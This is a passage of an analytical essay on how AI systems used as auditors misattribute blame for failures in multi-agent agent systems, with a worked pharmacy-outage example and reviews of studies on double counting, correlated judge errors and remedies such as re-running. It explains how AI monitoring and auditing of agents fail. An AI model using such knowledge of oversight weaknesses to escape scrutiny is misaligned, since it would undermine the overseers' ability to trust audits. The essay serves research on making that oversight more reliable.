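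Disagreement among experts is a more serious objection. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that had led to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. Some disagreements were about strategy. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with writing code first.

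They then asked each model three times and ranked the steps by how often it named them. A score of 1 means that the ranking matches the experts' votes perfectly:

| | Long logs | Short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | .13 | .31 |
| GPT-5.1 | .37 | .78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .44 | .79 |

In and colleagues conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because they had to give a single answer, not because the models were weak. The results on short logs support this conclusion better than those on long logs, where even the best model's ranking was far from the experts'. Agreement with experts is also a doubtful standard. If experts mark harmless steps, as the software engineer in the restart experiment apparently did, a model can score well by marking the same steps.

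How much people disagree depends on the question. Before any discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored .72 for agreement on the agent at fault and .64 on the step at fault, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people sorting failures into defined categories reached .93 on a similar scale, and the best model's agreement with them was .83. An organization that only needs to know whether a fault lay with the agent or the task can therefore expect more reliable answers than one that needs the exact step.

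Inserted faults remove the need for annotators' opinions. In the *VERSE* experiment, the researchers knew which fault had turned each success into a failure. A model diagnosed 1,354 of these runs:

| What the model got right | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The faulty part of the system was on its list of suspects | 98.7% |
| The faulty part was its first choice | 62.0% |
| The exact step | 36.9% |
| The exact step or one next to it | 57.3% |

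The list named 2.9 parts on average, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks. Disagreement between annotators can't be the whole explanation, since the model missed the exact step 63 percent of the time when no annotator was involved. About a third of the misses were off by only one step.

Inserted faults may not resemble natural ones. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple check could perfectly identify the faults in one of their own artificial data sets by using a trace left by the editing. A model trained or tested on such data might detect the edit instead of the cause of the failure.

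### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Large collections of inserted faults make better experiments possible. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the creators of that collection inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the errors that changed the outcome to failure. Researchers could take one such fault and vary a single feature of the record at a time. If adding harmless steps lowers accuracy by more than it lowers the odds of guessing right, length itself is a problem. If restoring the agents' inputs raises accuracy, the record was missing information the model needed. Researchers could also keep the length fixed and change how soon the fault has a visible effect. A model that does worse only when the effect comes late has trouble tracing causes.

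A model can name the wrong step for many reasons, so causal judgment needs a more direct test. Researchers could ask the model to estimate the chance of success before and after each step, then compare its estimates with how often the agent succeeds when restarted from those points. If the model estimates a large drop where the restarts show none, it has misjudged the effect of that step. If its estimates are accurate but it still names a harmless step, the error more likely comes from how it understood the word "mistake".

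None of the benchmarks above measures explaining away, because the model has to name a cause, not estimate the probability of each possible one. A test would need runs with two possible faults, including some where either fault is enough to cause failure and some where failure requires both. The model would first estimate the probability of each fault, then learn that one had occurred and re-estimate the probability of the other. The researchers would set how often each fault occurs and could restart the system to measure how often each combination causes failure, so they could calculate the right answer as exactly as in the laboratory tasks.

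## How each error would distort an audit

Suppose an AI coding agent wrote the pharmacy's update, and after the outage the company asks a second AI system, the auditor, whether the agent's change was faulty. The rival explanation is a hardware fault, the failure of the cooling unit. Unless stated otherwise, each cause has a prior of .33 and a strength of .67, and the background rate is .20, as in the original example.

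The incident is invented, and each result is a derivation of what an auditor would conclude if it made a particular error. Nobody has observed these results in a real audit.

| Error | What the auditor knows | Correct probability that the change was faulty | Auditor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explaining away | Outage, hardware fault confirmed | .38 | .51 |
| Unlisted causes ignored | Outage, hardware fault ruled out | .64 | 1.00 |
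| Joint causes missed | Outage that needed both faults, hardware fault confirmed | 1.00 | .38 |
| Screening off ignored | Two reports of one alert | .50 | .80 |
| Causes wrongly linked | Outage, hardware fault confirmed | .38 | .48 |

The last three rows rest on further assumptions, which are given below.

### Suspicion that does not fall

Once the log confirms the cooling failure, the probability that the agent's change was faulty should fall from .51 to .38. An auditor that doesn't explain away leaves it at .51. This 13-point error matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. If the company suspends an agent whenever its change was more likely than not faulty, this auditor would have the agent suspended after every such incident, even though the change would have been sound in 62 of 100 cases. Those mistaken suspensions would mostly harm the agent's developers, and the pharmacy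 would lose a working update.

Laboratory results suggest that the strongest models seldom make this error. In Dettki's tests, the models that explained away least were mostly small. A company might well choose a small model to read long logs because it is cheap. Incident records also contain a lot of irrelevant detail. Dettki and colleagues report that irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, though chain-of-thought largely restored it.

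Studies of fault-finding agents are more worrying. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 48,000 simulated failures of cloud software. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, by Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), summarizes one of their findings, that an agent that had formed an early theory or picked up a hint from its prompt rarely changed course, even when later results contradicted it. Seegers and colleagues, who diagnose software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks, saw similar behavior in their own early experiments, where a single agent latched onto the cause suggested by whoever had filed the ticket.

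An auditor that behaved this way would keep suspecting the coding agent after learning of the cooling failure. But each cloud scenario had a single fault, so the scenarios can't show how a model treats two independent causes. These studies are therefore moderate evidence about the pharmacy's audit for open models and weak evidence for the strongest ones.

### Blame by elimination

Now suppose the log shows that the cooling unit worked all night. The probability of a faulty change should rise only to .64, because outages also happen for unlisted reasons. An auditor that assumes a strength of 1 and a background rate of 0 has only one explanation left, so it blames the agent with certainty, even though the change would have been sound in 36 of 100 such incidents.

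This auditor would look excellent on a test of explaining away. It answers .33 when the hardware fault is confirmed and 1.00 when the fault is ruled out, and the difference gives it a score of .67. An auditor with the right answers would score .26.

Even .64 overstates the case against the agent if the question is blame, because it is only the probability that the change was faulty. The probability that the fault helped cause the outage is .59. The "but for" test also requires that no unlisted cause would have produced the outage anyway:

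P(no outage without the faulty change) = (.33 × .67 × .80) / .377 = .47

The .377 is the probability of an outage when the cooling unit works. So even with the hardware ruled out, it is slightly more likely than not that the outage didn't depend on the agent's change. The auditor that ignores unlisted causes would set all three probabilities to 1.

Of the five errors, this one has the strongest evidence in strong models. In Dettki's thesis, GPT-5 at medium effort had a fitted background rate of .03 and an average strength of .88. With the pharmacy's prior, those values give .94, but the correct answer is .64. The prompts in that research didn't say whether the system often fails for unlisted reasons, so a model told that it does might answer differently.

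Real systems can have very high background rates. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) found that some servers in a banking system had anomalous logs in 82 to 87 percent of fault-free periods. Those servers were the root cause in only 8 to 15 percent of the incidents in which the anomalies appeared. If the anomaly in the pharmacy audit had a background rate of .85, ruling out the hardware fault would leave the agent's probability at .36, barely above its prior.

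The closest thing to a test of an AI auditor also points toward blame by elimination. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six AI agents, each handling one step for a different company. He planted a defect at one step. Each agent filed a report, which could name the step it suspected, and a separate model read the reports and decided where the defect had entered. When the agents were copies of GPT-4.1 mini, none of them named the true step in 59.5 percent of episodes. In those episodes, auditors found it this often:

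| Auditor and material | Found the true step |
|---|---|
| Mid-sized Qwen model, agents' reports | 4.1% |
| Same model, original documents | 60.3% |
| GPT-5, agents' reports | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, agents' reports | 13.5% |

Random guessing among the five possible steps would have scored 20 percent. The Qwen model almost always chose a step that some agent had proposed, as if the agents had named every possibility. When Arslan deleted only the line that named a suspected step, the model's score rose to 45.2 percent, so the suggestions caused much of the failure.

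This is only a partial test of the background rate, because the auditor knew that all six steps existed. The true source was therefore unsuspected rather than unlisted, and the auditor may have trusted agents that were closer to the events. The innocent party suffers either way. An incomplete list of suspects led these auditors to blame someone on the list, so the inference from laboratory to audit is stronger for this error than for the others. In the pharmacy, the blame may fall on whoever kept the best records. A coding agent that logs everything it does is easier to list as a suspect than a worn cable, which leaves no record.

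### When the outage needed both faults

Suppose instead that the agent's change made the servers run hotter, which was harmless as long as the cooling worked, so the outage needed both faults. If nothing else could have caused it, the change must have been faulty, and confirming the hardware fault doesn't alter that. An auditor that assumes either fault was enough would lower its estimate of the probability that the change was faulty to .38. If the two faults together had a .67 chance of causing an outage, and other causes had the usual background rate of .20, the right estimate would be .64, and the auditor would still be 26 points too low.

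This error favors the agent because the maintenance team takes all the blame. The company repairs the cooling unit but leaves the change in place, so the next cooling failure brings the system down again and harms customers.

An auditor often won't know whether either cause is enough or both are needed. If it considers these two rules equally likely and uses the same numbers for each, confirming the hardware fault should lower its estimate for the other cause only from .50 to .46. An auditor whose estimate hardly changes may therefore be allowing for joint causes, and someone who sees only its estimates could mistake this for a failure to explain away.

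Some current models are much more likely than others to miss joint causes. In the experiments by Samiei and colleagues, GPT-5 usually found the right answer when two objects had to act together, while o4-mini usually didn't. But those models could run their own trials, and the pharmacy is unlikely to repeat the outage so that its auditor can test a cause. Among people in the same study, 82 percent of those who experimented chose the right rule, compared with 69 percent of those who only watched. Nobody tested models in the watching condition, so GPT-5 may do worse at reading a log than its result suggests.

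The audit's format also matters, because an auditor that had to name one decisive step, as the definition used by Chen and colleagues requires, would leave out one of two necessary faults even if it understood both. The risk is therefore real for weaker models and for audit formats that allow only one cause, but we can infer little from the laboratory evidence about a strong model that is free to name several.

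### One alert counted twice

A monitoring system raises an alert that names the agent's change. Before the alert, the probability that the agent is at fault is .20, and the alert is four times likelier if it is at fault than if it isn't. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of fault divided by the probability of no fault:

- before the alert, .20 / .80 = 1/4
- after the alert, 1/4 × 4 = 1, a probability of .50

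An engineer's note and a supplier's ticket then repeat the alert, though neither writer has checked anything. Once the alert is known, these reports add no evidence about the fault, so belief should stay at .50. An auditor that treats the two reports as separate alerts multiplies the prior odds by four twice and reaches odds of 4, a probability of .80. A third copy would raise it to .94. This error harms whoever the original alert named, and the harm grows with the number of people who pass the alert on.

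Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this with numerical problems in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Each problem had two sources with three reports apiece, and each report was right 65 percent of the time. The prompt stated exactly how much reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning turned off, gave three identical copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports. If that weight carried over to the pharmacy's alert, three copies would raise belief to .93 instead of .50. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, instead stayed too close to the prior.

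Many real reports partly depend on earlier ones. In the same study, when dependence was moderate, a second report that agreed with the first provided about half as much evidence as an independent one. An engineer who reads the alert and then checks part of the log also writes a partly dependent report, so if she confirms the alert, her note should move belief somewhat above .50.

Models did worse when the prompt contained ordinary text without probabilities. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models news reports that made false claims about invented people. The models accepted the claims as true this often:

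| | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64 to 76 percent could be chance, but its fall to zero looks like an overcorrection, since a single source should still count as one report. When Gemini could also answer "unsure", it did so every time it saw the note, so it may have been withholding judgment rather than rejecting the claims. It accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36 percent when a note said that the reports were rewrites of one story.

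Other results are mixed. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discount exact repetition. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured how much models' choices changed when reports came from separate original records instead of a shared one. Across 13 models, the change ranged from almost nothing to 70 percentage points. For GPT-6 Sol, the change was 0.7 points in one arrangement of the evidence and 42.3 in another.

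A strong model would probably avoid double counting if the incident file stated where each report came from. Incident files often don't, and people in different departments will describe the same alert in different words. The case for expecting this error in an audit is therefore fairly strong for small models, and for strong models it depends on how clearly the file identifies its sources.

The auditor's finding can also repeat an agent's false alarm. In Arslan's supply chain, the auditor accused nobody in any of the 7,996 defect-free episodes in which all the agents stayed silent. In defect-free episodes where an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party 34.4 percent of the time with one set of agents and 62.6 percent with the other. A manager who treated the alarm and the audit as separate pieces of evidence would often count the alarm twice.

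### Guilt by association

The cooling failure alone is not evidence about the agent's work. An auditor that wrongly links the two causes would think worse of the agent's developers because the maintenance team had made a mistake. Suppose it correctly believes that 33 percent of changes are faulty overall, but wrongly believes that the figure is 43 percent when the cooling fails. After the outage, confirming the cooling failure would lower its estimate that the change was faulty from 53 to 48 percent. The correct drop is from 51 to 38 percent, so the 10-point error would cancel more than half of the explaining away.

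This error harms the developers, who may never have dealt with the cooling unit. It could harm them even without an outage, if a routine inspection found a maintenance failure and the auditor then marked their agent as a higher risk.

A defender of the auditor could reply that the two failures may have a common cause, such as budget cuts that affected both teams. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that cuts have linked the teams so closely that 80 percent of cooling failures coincide with a faulty change. The right answer after the outage and the confirmed hardware fault is then .43, not .38. An auditor with some reason to suspect the cuts could defend .43.

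That reason has to come from the record, such as a budget or a manager responsible for both teams. The cooling failure doesn't provide one, because in this example cooling units fail equally often with and without the cuts. If the auditor can't point to such a reason, the link is just an assumption that failures go together.

In Dettki's tests, only a minority of models treated independent causes as linked, and the strongest did not. These tests are an imperfect guide to real audits because their prompts included the information that each cause could act independently, which a real incident file won't. If a model links two teams in a real audit, the link may be real, so this error is hard to recognize from the auditor's estimates alone.

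### Several auditors, one mistake

A company that doesn't trust one auditor may ask several and act only if they agree. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each auditor blames the agent 80 percent of the time when it is at fault and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, and the prior is again .20:

| Auditors who all blame the agent | Probability that it is at fault |
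|---|---|
| One | .50 |
| Three with independent errors | .94 |
| Three with an error correlation of .56 | .59 |
| Three copies that always agree | .50 |

The row with a correlation of .56 is based on the assumption that the auditors give one shared verdict 56 percent of the time and otherwise judge separately. Under that assumption, adding two more auditors raises the probability only 9 percentage points above the level supported by one auditor's verdict.

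The .56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a prompt was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

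effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × .56) = 1.4

Choosing models from different companies didn't make their errors less correlated. Across a wider set of six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of .42, compared with .40 for pairs of Gemini models. Pairs of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only .07, but the small models were much less accurate. Two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds had correlations of .36 to .39, so retraining a model doesn't make it an independent auditor either.

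Using more models as judges adds little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the human annotators were worth 5.8 independent judges on the same measure, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' similarity.

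Models also tend to make the same mistakes on other kinds of question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87 percent agreement among models that answered wrong. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5 percent), even though at least one of the 15 gave the right answer to nearly every question.

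None of these studies measured whether auditors' errors are correlated when they look for the cause of an incident. They probably are, because auditors of the same incident usually read the same file. The auditors in Arslan's test came from several companies, and all of them did badly when the agents' reports pointed to the wrong steps. A misleading file is a shared cause of the auditors' mistakes, and using a different model does not remove it.

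Some working systems already count agreement as evidence. In the workflow that Seegers and colleagues built, several AI analysts examine a truck failure with different methods, and a hypothesis ranks higher if more of them reach it. The analysts work in separate sessions but share a summary of the evidence. On 12 past incidents, the workflow put the faulty file among its top three hypotheses 10 times, compared with 8 for a single agent. An expert accepted one of the top hypotheses in nine cases, and in eight of those, several analysts had contributed to the highest-ranked hypothesis the expert accepted. This is weaker support for agreement than it appears, because agreement had helped those hypotheses reach the top. In one case, the only analyst to find a fully correct explanation was the one that had seen the reporter's theory, and a ranking that rewards agreement would count against that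 explanation.

When auditors share errors, the same people can lose every time. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, while independent random choices would have left out fewer than 1 percent. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any good judge would reject. If an AI auditor wrongly blamed a developer's agent, the developer would face a similar problem on appeal, since a second AI auditor with the same file would probably repeat the mistake.

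## What reduces the errors

Adding more AI auditors helps little when they make the same mistakes, so most proposed remedies change how a single auditor works. Researchers have usually tested these remedies by scoring a model's answers against a hidden rule or experts' labels. Re-running a failed system with one step changed is a more direct test, because it shows whether that step affected the outcome.

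### Looking for evidence against a theory

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three rising numbers. Someone who guessed "rising by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 would get a yes, even though the guess was wrong. Trying 1, 2, 7 would have refuted the guess, because those numbers also get a yes but don't rise by two.

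*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a similar game of 45 rounds. In each round, a model stated its guess and tested a triple, usually one that fit the guess. The paper then tested two instructions that help people. Under "Think in opposites", the model had to take one property of its last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. Under "Dual goal", it had to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't.

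| Share of games solved | No added instruction | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reasoned first | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models that answered directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline gain, from 42 to 56 percent, covers only the models that reasoned first. Across all eleven models, the average rose from 32 to 39 percent.

Models can also improve without seeking more contrary evidence. When three Qwen models reasoned before answering, they solved more games (32 percent, up from 21) but proposed a smaller share of triples that contradicted their guesses. A test that fits a guess can still refute it if the real rule is narrower. For example, an investigator who believes that every update causes an outage can find out she is wrong by checking only the nights with updates.

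Jhaveri and colleagues also tried the "think in opposites" instruction on the blicket test, in which a model must find which objects light up a machine. Models that reasoned before answering improved from 52 to 62 percent, while those that answered directly stayed at about 44 percent. These averages combine games where one object was enough with games where several had to act together, so they don't show whether the instruction helps with joint causes.

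Training can partly replace the instruction. A small Qwen model trained on its own "think in opposites" answers from the number game did better on the blicket test, though not as well as with the instruction itself. It also solved 60 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems within six attempts, up from 33 percent before the training. The researchers told the model each time it gave a wrong answer, which is feedback an auditor doesn't get.

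In an audit, this remedy best suits the agents that Riddell and colleagues studied, which rarely gave up an early theory. It might also help with unlisted causes. If the pharmacy's last outage followed an update, thinking in opposites would mean looking for an outage that didn't follow one. Finding one on a night when the cooling also worked would prove that something else can bring the system down. The number game gives some support for this, because the models had to think of the rules themselves, whereas the blicket test gave them every possible cause.

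### Adding possibilities during an investigation

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* describes a more elaborate approach, in which a program around the model proposes new theories as evidence comes in. The agents had solved every standard blicket game, so the researchers changed the rule without warning partway through. At first, objects A and B had to be on the machine together to activate it. After several successes, it needed C, D and E instead.

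All three versions of the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain version had only the task description. The second also followed set stages: test single objects, test combinations, weigh the theories, and verify. The full version added four monitors, which used a smaller model to score recent results from 0 to 10. One monitor, for example, scored how strongly the results suggested that a rule had stopped working. When that score reached 6, the program sent the agent a message that the rule seemed to have changed and added a stage for investigating this.

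| 50 games each | Plain | Stages | Stages and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| Gave up without lighting the machine again after the change | 14% | 28% | 6% |
| Right, if it did light the machine again | 22 of 30 | 31 of 33 | 41 of 43 |

(In the remaining games, the agent answered correctly before the rule changed.)

The stages helped agents work out the new rule, and the monitors stopped them from answering too early. Some agents in the middle row probably did see evidence of the change, although the paper says they saw none. It sorts the games by how often the machine lit up, so an agent that saw A and B fail and answered "A and B" anyway would also be in that row. A monitor that responds to such failures could hardly help an agent that hadn't seen one.

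The benefit depended on how difficult the new rule was. When C alone was enough after the change, the full version was right in 89 percent of 110 games and the plain version in 87 percent. The researchers, who work at the company Amigo AI, tested only one family of models, and they chose the measure in the last row after seeing early results.

This remedy makes a model consider something its instructions left out, but only if the designers anticipated it. They wrote all four monitors in advance, including the one for a changed rule. None of them would cover an unforeseen cause, such as a worn cable at the pharmacy.

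The monitors also did not improve accuracy in the condition most like a real incident. When the right objects lit the machine only 70 percent of the time, the plain version was right in 77 percent of games and the full version in 73 percent. A monitor usually detected that the results were inconsistent, but the agent could not distinguish a cause that had failed to light the machine from an object that was not a cause. The pharmacy's two causes, with strengths of .67, would present the same difficulty.

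### Tracing errors through a log

Two methods for finding the responsible step in an agent log make the model map how the steps depend on each other before it chooses. In *DCFA*, Wang and colleagues do this as follows:

1. A model lists every small deviation in the log and gives a reason for each.
2. It draws arrows between steps. An arrow requires that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to produce it.
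3. It proposes a responsible step, using the arrows, the log and the correct answer to the task.
4. Another model writes a corrected version of the log. For each step, it predicts the outcome if everything up to that step were corrected and the rest stayed as it was. A step's score is the improvement over the prediction for the step before.
5. Starting from the proposed step, a program follows the arrows in both directions for as long as the scores are positive.
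6. The model chooses one of the steps collected on the way.

Across six models, this method found the right step in an average of 44.8 percent of short logs, compared with 20.8 percent for a plain prompt. On long logs, the figures were 20.7 and 3.7 percent. Most of the gain came from the first three stages, which took about 32 seconds per log. The last three raised accuracy by only about 3 points and brought the time to 300 seconds.

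The rule for drawing arrows has a serious weakness for audits, because a model that applied it strictly would connect an outage only to a cause that acted alone. If the pharmacy's outage needed both faults, neither was enough by itself, so neither gets an arrow. If each fault was enough by itself and both occurred, neither was necessary, so again neither gets an arrow.

The predictions in stage 4 can also point to the wrong step. For example, the agents ordered 400 boxes of medicine because the sales agent misreported a figure of 40. If the log is corrected only through the sales agent's report, the next message still contains a draft order for 400. A model that took the uncorrected messages literally would predict the same bad order and attribute the fix to a later step.

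Liao and colleagues start from the visible failure and do not need the correct answer:

1. A model works out from the task what success would require, and finds the step where the failure became visible.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and records which steps used information from which others.
3. It works backward from the failure and keeps only the steps whose information fed into it.
4. It goes forward through these steps and marks where an error began, spread, changed or disappeared. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
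5. It picks up to two suspects from the traced errors and up to two from the loops.
6. It judges whether a small correction to each suspect would have prevented the failure, and chooses one.

In the stock order, this should clear the ordering agent, which only passed on the wrong figure. To measure what the structure contributes, Liao and colleagues kept the final judgment the same and changed how GPT-4o picked the suspects:

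| Source of suspects | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Model's direct choice | 29.4% | 19.0% |
| Traced errors only | 33.3% | 31.0% |
| Loops only | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Both | 50.0% | 32.8% |

Tracing may not account for all of the improvement. The method also includes written rules for assigning responsibility, for instance when one agent makes a plan and another carries it out, and these rules may match the conventions of the experts who labeled the logs. With this method, three newer open models scored about 40 percent on short logs, worse than GPT-4o, so the prompts may suit GPT-4o in particular. The newest models do about as well on those logs with a plain prompt, and neither study tested whether a map of the log would help them further.

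Both methods help a model distinguish a cause from its symptoms and from harmless slips, but they treat only steps in the log as possible causes. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that follow neither of its two patterns. Both methods also rely on a model's opinion of what a correction would have done, which may be wrong.

### Running the system again

The way to replace that opinion with evidence is to make the correction and see what happens. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, did this for teams of agents that search the web. Their program restores a failed run to a suspected step, rewrites the plan or instruction given there, and lets the agents continue, three times over. The results for 234 suspicions were:

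| Result | Suspicions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed: at least two of the three runs succeeded | 49 |
| Partly confirmed: the agents made the change and got further | 16 |
| Refuted: the agents made the change and got little or no further | 46 |
| Unclear | 123 |

Many results were unclear because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. One agent was told to jump to the end of a web page, but it had no tool for that and moved down a single screen. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the method solved three of the unclear cases.

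Some of the 49 confirmations may be luck, since a failed run sometimes succeeds on a second try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a data set in which re-running alone fixed 6.9 percent of failures. When they restarted their own failed runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7 percent succeeded. At least two of three runs would succeed by chance about 1 percent of the time at the lower rate and about 19 percent at the higher rate. Ma and colleagues, who confirmed 21 percent of their suspicions, did not re-run unchanged steps for comparison.

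Canale and Soulis made that comparison. In their simulated back office of an online retailer, a model reads a failed run, picks one step, and proposes a replacement action for it. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. Over 62 failures, 13 models scored between 32 and 51 points, too close to rank reliably. In one case, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries. Most models rewrote the email to the customer, which raised successes from one in five to at least four in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund instead, and successes fell from three in five to none.

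A repair that works does not settle who is to blame. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy would fix the run, and so would correcting the refund.

Re-running is in effect a "but for" test, so it also misses causes that were each enough on their own to produce the outcome, unless the investigator removes them together. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of suspected causes.

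Because outcomes vary by chance, measuring a success rate near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs, and each comparison needs two such rates. A re-run may also differ from the original in ways that nobody notices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a system whose tools sometimes failed at random. The re-runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. Re-runs can therefore agree with one another without matching the original run, although none of these differences changed whether the task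 succeeded.

Exact repetition may be impossible when a company runs the model on its own servers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes repeating a step many times and comparing the spread of outcomes, a method tested so far on artificial cases. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) cautions that averaging over more re-runs cannot generally remove a systematic difference between the re-runs and the original conditions. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes an option that takes less computation, which is to change what the model reads at one decision and compare only that decision. This avoids unrelated differences later in the run, but it doesn't show whether the decision affected the outcome.

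Re-running also requires preparation. Ma and colleagues could not use published failure logs because they contained the agents' messages but not the saved states needed to restart the agents. The pharmacy would need a copy of its servers and some way to overheat the copy.

With such a copy, the pharmacy could measure the background rate by running the system with a sound update and working cooling, so no model would have to guess it. If 20 of 100 such runs still failed, something unlisted would be causing outages at a rate of .20, even if nobody knew what it was. But the copy can reveal only the causes it reproduces, so it would not show the effect of a worn cable in the real server room.

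### Pairing models with people

People and models make different errors, and Dettki and colleagues suggest that these could offset each other. Suppose a manager at the pharmacy never revises her suspicion of the update after hearing about the cooling unit, and an AI auditor assumes that the two listed causes are sufficient and that there are no others. Their estimates that the update was faulty would be:

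| Cooling failure | Correct | Manager | Auditor | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | .38 | .51 | .33 | .42 |
| Ruled out | .64 | .51 | 1.00 | .75 |

The average is closer to the truth than either estimate, but only by a point or two. Dividing the work would reduce the error more. If the manager supplied the background rate of .20 and the correct strengths, and the auditor did the calculation, they would get both answers right.

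Neither arrangement helps if the manager simply accepts the auditor's account, and research on AI advice in general gives some reason to worry that managers will. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely, and an auditor's account of an incident is usually both long and plausible. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of an AI system's explanations reported relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because skeptical people are more likely to look at evidence. Still, some participants judged the advice by looking for logical fallacies in the explanations, so people do not always accept them.

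A human reviewer may also be biased against an AI agent under investigation. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people gave an AI an average causal rating of 73 and a human 60, though they blamed the two about equally. The difference in ratings depended on the version of the story, so it need not reflect a general bias.

These studies did not test whether people correct an AI's mistaken account of an incident. An experiment could give people an incident file and an auditor's report that omits the true cause, and ask half of them to list the causes themselves before reading the report. If that half found the omitted cause more often, companies would have a cheap safeguard against omissions, which the other remedies mostly do not fix. A technician who has seen the worn cable can list it even if it isn't in any log.
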